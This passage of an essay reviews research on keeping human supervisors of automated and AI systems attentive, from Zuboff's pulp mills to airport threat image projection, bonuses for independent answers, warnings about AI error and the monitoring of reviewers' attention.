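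Shoshana Zuboff gave a more mixed account two decades later. Her 1981 paper, *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, opens with an airline pilot whose job no longer felt the same. For her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*, she studied pulp mills where operators had moved from the factory floor to computer screens. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, the work became cleaner and safer but also more abstract, and the skills operators had built over years seemed unnecessary. Some operators did not trust the computer, while others relied on it so completely that they couldn't recognise a problem on the floor unless it appeared on the screen.

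Operators who doubted their screens tried to regain contact with the physical process. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a critical review of Zuboff's book, describes how they used cameras to watch floors they had once walked, and learned to picture a room full of pulp when they saw a dash on the screen. Zuboff thought computers could help workers understand production better and give them more say in it, but also that managers could use them for control. The Los Angeles Times' *In the Age of the Smart Machine by Shoshana Zuboff* (1988) reports that she considered both outcomes probable and thought workers would likely face closer scrutiny in the short term.

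### What made watching satisfying

Responsibility seems to have made control-room work satisfying when operators could act on it. Blauner's operators could adjust the process and see the result, while the tutors wrote comments that changed nothing for two months. Bainbridge warned that responsibility can become a burden for operators who lack the skill to take over. Making a radiologist accountable for an AI's drafts may therefore not make the job more rewarding unless the radiologist also has the time and authority to correct them, and some way of learning whether the corrections were right.

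Teamwork has the most consistent support across the old and new studies. Chemical operators worked in crews, and both the tutors and the oncology staff valued seeing how colleagues handled difficult cases. Teamwork may also make oversight more reliable, since a colleague can notice an error or a lapse of attention. Uber lost this check when it removed the second person from its test cars.

Operators who could move around got a break from their instruments and could compare the readings with the machinery. Zuboff's operators lost both when they moved to the control room. The nearest equivalent for someone checking AI is being able to set aside the AI's account and examine the original evidence, as a radiologist does by opening the scan.

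Varied incidents are the hardest feature to preserve. Blauner's operators had breakdowns to solve, and the oncology staff became more attentive when a case was unusual. But employers who buy better AI want fewer breakdowns, and each improvement leaves the supervisor with less to do. None of these studies followed the same supervisors as an AI's errors went from common to rare, so they cannot show how satisfied supervisors would be once the interesting problems were gone.

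## Tests of remedies

Employers can change parts of a supervisor's job, though they can't easily bring back the breakdowns that kept Blauner's chemical operators interested. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list more than twenty such changes. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that checking requires. Their paper collects proposals and reports no experiments. Most of the proposals come from older research on automation and decision-making, so the evidence for them often comes from people who were not checking AI.

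| Measure | Best evidence | Tests with people checking AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and shorter watches | Airport X-ray screening | None known |
| Rotation between work with and without AI | Indirect only | None known |
| Regular practice without AI | Accounts from radiation oncology staff | None known |
| Planted errors with feedback | Airport screening and laboratory searches | Simulated workers only |
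| Pay for independent answers | Online experiment | One, lasting five minutes |
| Warnings about AI error | Three experiments | Short, with mixed results |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Research on AI advice | Some, but not on long watches |
| Sending people only suspicious cases | Experiment with a simulated assistant | One, with no gain in detection |
| Tracking the supervisor's attention | Laboratory searches | None known |

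### Breaks, shorter watches and rotation

Rest should restore attention that fades during a watch, as it did for Mackworth's volunteers. European airport security rules apply this idea by letting officers screen X-ray images of baggage for up to 20 minutes at a stretch, after which they must take a ten-minute break or change tasks. According to *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), the limit probably comes from vigilance experiments rather than research on baggage.

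Buser and colleagues tested a longer limit on screening sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned officers to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed enough sessions. One group of 22 could screen for up to an hour and stop sooner if they felt tired, while the other 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The screening software sometimes added a picture of a threat to the image of a real bag, and the researchers measured how many of these threats each officer caught. The detection rate was 85.5% in the one-hour group and 85.7% in the 20-minute group. Sessions in the one-hour group averaged only 35 minutes, so the result is better evidence about half-hour sessions than about hour-long ones.

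Officers in the first group caught fewer threats over a session only when they inspected bags at a high rate. In 2016, Meuter and Lacherez found the same pattern in airport data. When officers inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At slower rates, detection held steady. Boredom does not explain this well, because it should have lowered detection more in the slower sessions.

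Breaks seem to improve comfort more than detection. In an earlier simulation, *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), some officers took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others worked for an hour straight. Breaks reduced distress but made no difference to performance. At the airport, however, officers with the longer limit reported no more distress than the others and were more engaged. Buser and colleagues suggest that they may have liked deciding for themselves when to stop. On average, these officers considered about half an hour of work ideal and found it hard to continue after about 40 minutes.

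These officers had help that many AI supervisors lack. They worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, a planted threat appeared about every six minutes (calculated from the group's averages), and they learned immediately whether they had caught it. A radiologist who sees one bad draft a week gets no such reminders, so these results don't show that 35 minutes of checking drafts would be safe.

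Breaks also take up staff time. To keep two screens staffed, an employer needs three people if each takes ten minutes off after every 20 minutes of work. If the breaks come after every 40 minutes, five people can cover four screens. Rotation loses less staff time if the other task is useful. But differences between individual officers explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload and the other factors in the model combined. An airport might therefore gain more from careful selection and training than from a stricter timetable.

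Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation for AI oversight too, and suggest that several people share long or high-stakes tasks in shifts. In one kind of rotation, workers would alternate between doing a task with AI and doing it alone, which would also keep their skills in use. But this could make them less satisfied. In the ChatGPT experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues, people were more bored when they returned to working without AI. An employer would also lose some of the time that AI saves, which is why the administrator in radiation oncology objected to regular manual practice. The employee there who kept planning by hand had chosen to, and might have resented being ordered to do it.

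Some researchers have tried to make watchers more alert instead of shortening the watch. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe a study in which a weak electric current to the scalp improved performance on Mackworth's clock at least as much as caffeine did. Other studies found that such currents gave no benefit or worsened performance. Background music has improved detection in visual vigilance tasks. It is cheap and might make dull work more pleasant, but it could distract someone reading long AI drafts.

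### Planted threats and bursts of common targets

Buser and colleagues measured detection with threat image projection, a system that many countries require at airports. It inserts stored pictures of guns, knives or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The officer marks anything suspicious and then learns whether it was a planted picture. In the airport study, about 2% of images contained a planted picture, so officers saw them far more often than real threats.

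The system is meant to make officers less likely to miss things because they are rare. It also gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* links such feedback to job motivation. Something similar might address the tutors' complaint that they never learned whether their reviews mattered.

Jeremy Wolfe's group tried concentrating the extra targets into a short burst. In a 2013 study, newly trained airport officers examined five sets of X-ray images, with threats common in the fourth set and rare in the others. Officers detected threats better in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* attributes such gains to expectations, because people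 take the burst as a sign that targets are fairly common and stay more willing to report them afterwards. This can also produce more false alarms, as it did in the group's earlier experiments.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* compared giving searchers a burst of extra displays with scattering extra targets through their work. In its first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Some students also got a burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered among the rest, all with a T. Students received feedback only on the extra displays. Both methods improved detection in the original 250 by about the same amount. An employer can also use scattered targets to notice when someone's detection begins to slip.

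In a later experiment with two target letters, T and O, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked sooner at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, and were more likely to look at the target at all, though they did not inspect more of the display. This suggests that planted targets can improve where people look, as well as how readily they report what they see.

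But when every planted target was the same one of the two letters, students got better at finding only that letter. So if a firm planted only lung errors, radiologists might get no better at noticing a missed fracture, even if they never tried to guess what the firm would plant.

The amount of extra work depends on how many targets the employer plants. Planted targets took up a sixth of the students' displays, compared with about 2% of the airport officers' images. Security staff also have to screen a bag again after a planted picture appears in it. Researchers have obtained a similar effect with less extra work by falsely telling people that they had missed targets, but an employer who did this would risk losing the staff's trust.

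Planted targets may offer little advantage over a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them in a breast-screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes one experiment in which pairs missed fewer rare targets, and another in which detection improved when each person looked for a different type of target. Other experiments found no benefit from working in pairs.

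Adding a second reader can reduce the number of errors caught. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* (2026), a practitioner's essay, cites a 2018 study in which pairs monitoring an automated system detected fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs received no individual feedback, so each person may have relied on the other. Planted errors could reduce this problem if each reader had to find them separately and received individual results.

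### Paying people to think for themselves

Based on their theory, Yin and colleagues recommend a bonus for each planted error that a worker corrects. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a different bonus, which rewards people for answering without the AI. They note that a sensible person may accept an AI's answer even when their own would be better, because working out their own takes effort.

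Suppose a right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and answering alone takes effort worth λ. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, the person does best to accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

For example, suppose a right answer earns 6, a wrong one earns 0, and the effort of answering without the AI costs 1. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept the answer of any AI that is right more than about 63% of the time. A bonus for each correct independent answer, equal to the effort cost divided by the person's accuracy (λ ÷ P_H, here 1.25), removes this reason to defer to a worse AI.

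In the experiment, 180 online participants had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence with each image, and could accept the answer or choose one of 16 categories themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more if they chose it themselves. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 more if they chose it themselves on an image where the AI had low confidence. The most anyone could earn was the same in each group.

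| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer alone but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed, of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

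Both bonuses made people less likely to accept the AI's answer directly. But many participants in the second group chose to answer on their own and then entered the same answer the AI had given. Some probably agreed with the AI, but several admitted they did this for the bonus. An employer who paid workers for every sign of independent work could therefore get many more clicks without better decisions.

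The targeted bonus worked better, with the largest gain on images where people usually beat the AI. Participants who received it also reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by average images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. The targeted bonus would therefore suit work where a wrong answer does more harm than a slow one. Holstein and colleagues did not measure whether participants enjoyed the task, but the extra load could make a full day of it unpleasant.

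The evidence for better accuracy is also weaker than the reported significance tests suggest, which gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise. In an unweighted comparison between groups of 60, overall differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, and so could the seven-point gain on the images where people did best. The change in how often people accepted the AI's answer is too large to be easily explained by chance.

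Using the scheme at work would also require an AI whose confidence ratings are lower when it is likely to be wrong. If a coding agent gives a high confidence rating to code with a silent defect, a bonus tied to low confidence gives the developer no reason to look for the defect. Participants saw AI errors often, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a bonus would keep someone attentive through hundreds of correct answers.

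### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning costs much less than a bonus. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether each patient had an invented disease. An AI gave advice on 60 pictures. It was wrong about all ten pictures with one particular mix of colours, such as 40% dark and 60% light, and right about the rest.

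The table shows how often participants misjudged those ten pictures while they had the AI's help. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its two versions of the task.

| Experiment and message | No warning | With the message | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 29% | 13% | – |
| First: "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 29% | 20% | – |
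| Second: AI systems can be biased and make errors | 30% | 17% | – |
| Third: the same general warning | 35% | 32% | 4% |

The first two experiments suggest that warnings help, although the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages could be due to chance. In the third experiment, the general warning made no clear difference while people were using the AI. In the second and third experiments combined, error rates were 24% with the warning and 32% without it, a modest benefit. Participants in the third experiment who got the warning still did far worse than those who had no AI.

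The researchers then switched the AI off and had participants judge more pictures. On the mix that the AI had always got wrong, those who had received a warning in the third experiment erred 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people avoid adopting the AI's bias. This is plausible, but the difference between the two groups that had used the AI could also be due to chance.

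In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed much of the bad advice, so they may have needed to know where the AI went wrong rather than how often. A warning that it misjudged pictures with a slight majority of one colour would have shown them which pictures to examine. Developers of real systems can give such warnings only about weaknesses they have already found.

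Warnings probably do little to make the work better or worse, but they can cause needless distrust. Vicente and Matute cite research in which people trusted a fair model less after a warning about bias. Satisfaction with the AI was a poor guide to how well people checked it. In all three experiments, participants who followed more of its bad advice tended to find it more helpful.

Explaining the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Vicente and Matute cite a review that found explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to judge AI output critically and to recognise when their own attention is fading. That might work better than an on-screen message, but they report no trial of it with people overseeing AI agents.

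### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people see an AI's answer first, it can become the starting point for their own thinking, which psychologists call anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. An employer can then compare the two to learn how often the AI changed someone's mind and whether the change was an improvement. This order would also have stopped Holstein and colleagues' participants from collecting a bonus for repeating the AI's answer.

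Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer guarantees that someone has examined the evidence, but that person may still give up a correct answer afterwards. Some of the radiologists in training changed their assessments simply because they trusted the AI more than themselves.

The practitioner's essay suggests a trial of a few weeks in which programmers read a proposed code change and write down a provisional verdict or the main risk before opening the AI's recommendation. The essay calls this new order the easiest change to make in one review process its author helped redesign, but gives no figures on whether people caught more errors.

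Changing the screen to hide the AI's draft until the person has judged the case takes little work, but judging every case first takes much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a radiologist needs two minutes to check a draft, but five to read the scan alone and then compare. Reading the scan first in every case would raise the average from 2 to 5 minutes. Doing so in a random tenth of cases would raise it to 2.3 minutes and still give some regular practice, although it might not make the radiologist more careful with the other nine tenths.

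Workers may dislike the extra effort. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. The markers in Faas and colleagues' workshops also became frustrated when they tried to re-mark every answer themselves. But the hospital physicist made a version of this exercise into a game by running a weekly contest to predict the AI's output. Judging first may bother people less when they do it occasionally, with colleagues, and learn how well they did.

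### Reviewing only the suspicious cases

An employer can also use software to choose which outputs a person sees. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a filter passes 50 outputs to the reviewer, including 8 of the faulty ones. Faulty outputs then make up 16% of what the reviewer sees, up from 1%. The reviewer checks a twentieth as many outputs but never sees the other two faulty ones.

Whether this catches more faults depends on how the reviewer responds. The first two rows of the table use the hypothetical watcher from the earlier discussion of prevalence, who adjusts the threshold to minimize mistakes. The third row is for a reviewer whose detection rate does not depend on prevalence.

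| Reviewer | Faults caught in all 1,000 outputs | Faults caught in the 50 selected |
|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2.5 for both sets | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| d′ falls to 1.5 for the selected outputs | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Always catches 80% | 8.0 | 6.4 |

In the first row, selection doubles the number of faults caught because the reviewer expects more of them and flags outputs more readily. The second row may be more realistic, because a filter that looks for suspicious outputs will also pass on many sound ones that resemble faulty ones, and the reviewer will find them harder to tell apart. The gain then almost disappears, although the reviewer would have much more time for each output. A steady reviewer catches fewer faults with the filter than without it, because the filter misses two of them.

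Yan tested this idea directly in an experiment with a simulated assistant and found no gain in detection. Claude Code's auto mode relies even more on selection.

Employers also need to find out what the filter misses. In the example, the 950 outputs that nobody sees contain two faults. A random sample of 100 of them has about an 80% chance of containing neither. To estimate how many faults get through, the employer would have to sample for a long time or add known errors to the outputs before they reach the filter.

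Selection could make the job more interesting by removing many repetitive approvals. Both the tutors and the markers liked being able to concentrate on some cases, but a day of only doubtful cases might be exhausting. Mitchell and colleagues suggest another way to reduce interruptions, by having a person review related changes together after the agent completes a logical unit of work. This spares the reviewer a long series of small approvals, but it works only if the agent can't do serious harm before the review.

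### Monitoring the supervisor's attention

After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced camera alerts that respond when a driver looks away. They would probably have caught Vasquez looking away, but they would be less useful with someone who watches the road while thinking about something else. Many of Casner and Schooler's pilots let their minds wander in this way while watching their instruments.

Eye-movement feedback has not reliably helped people search images. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments on showing people which parts of an image they had or had not examined. Only one found a significant benefit, and a near-exact repeat did not reproduce it. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) found no improvement. These systems guided people who were already searching, so the results don't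 rule out a benefit from alerting a driver who has stopped watching. In another experiment, recording searchers on video improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how people who work with AI agents review the agents' actions. Software could check whether reviewers spend less time on each action while approving just as many, or disagree with the agent less often as the day goes on. One of the paper's new proposals is to check whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake.

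All of these signals are ambiguous. A reviewer may disagree less often because the agent has improved, and may work faster because they have more experience. Reviewers can also learn to satisfy a measure, for instance by leaving a draft open without reading it.

Monitoring supervisors may also make their job worse. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. A supervisor who has to worry about every glance away has less autonomy and another source of strain. The European survey that included employee tracking did not isolate the effect of tracking on wellbeing.

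Planted errors are less intrusive than a camera and measure detection more directly, but employers can also use them to discipline workers. Some airports already send officers for more training if their monthly results on planted threats fall below a set standard. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could also trigger a break or a change of task. Workers might accept that more readily than a report to their manager, especially if the break did not count against their pay or targets.
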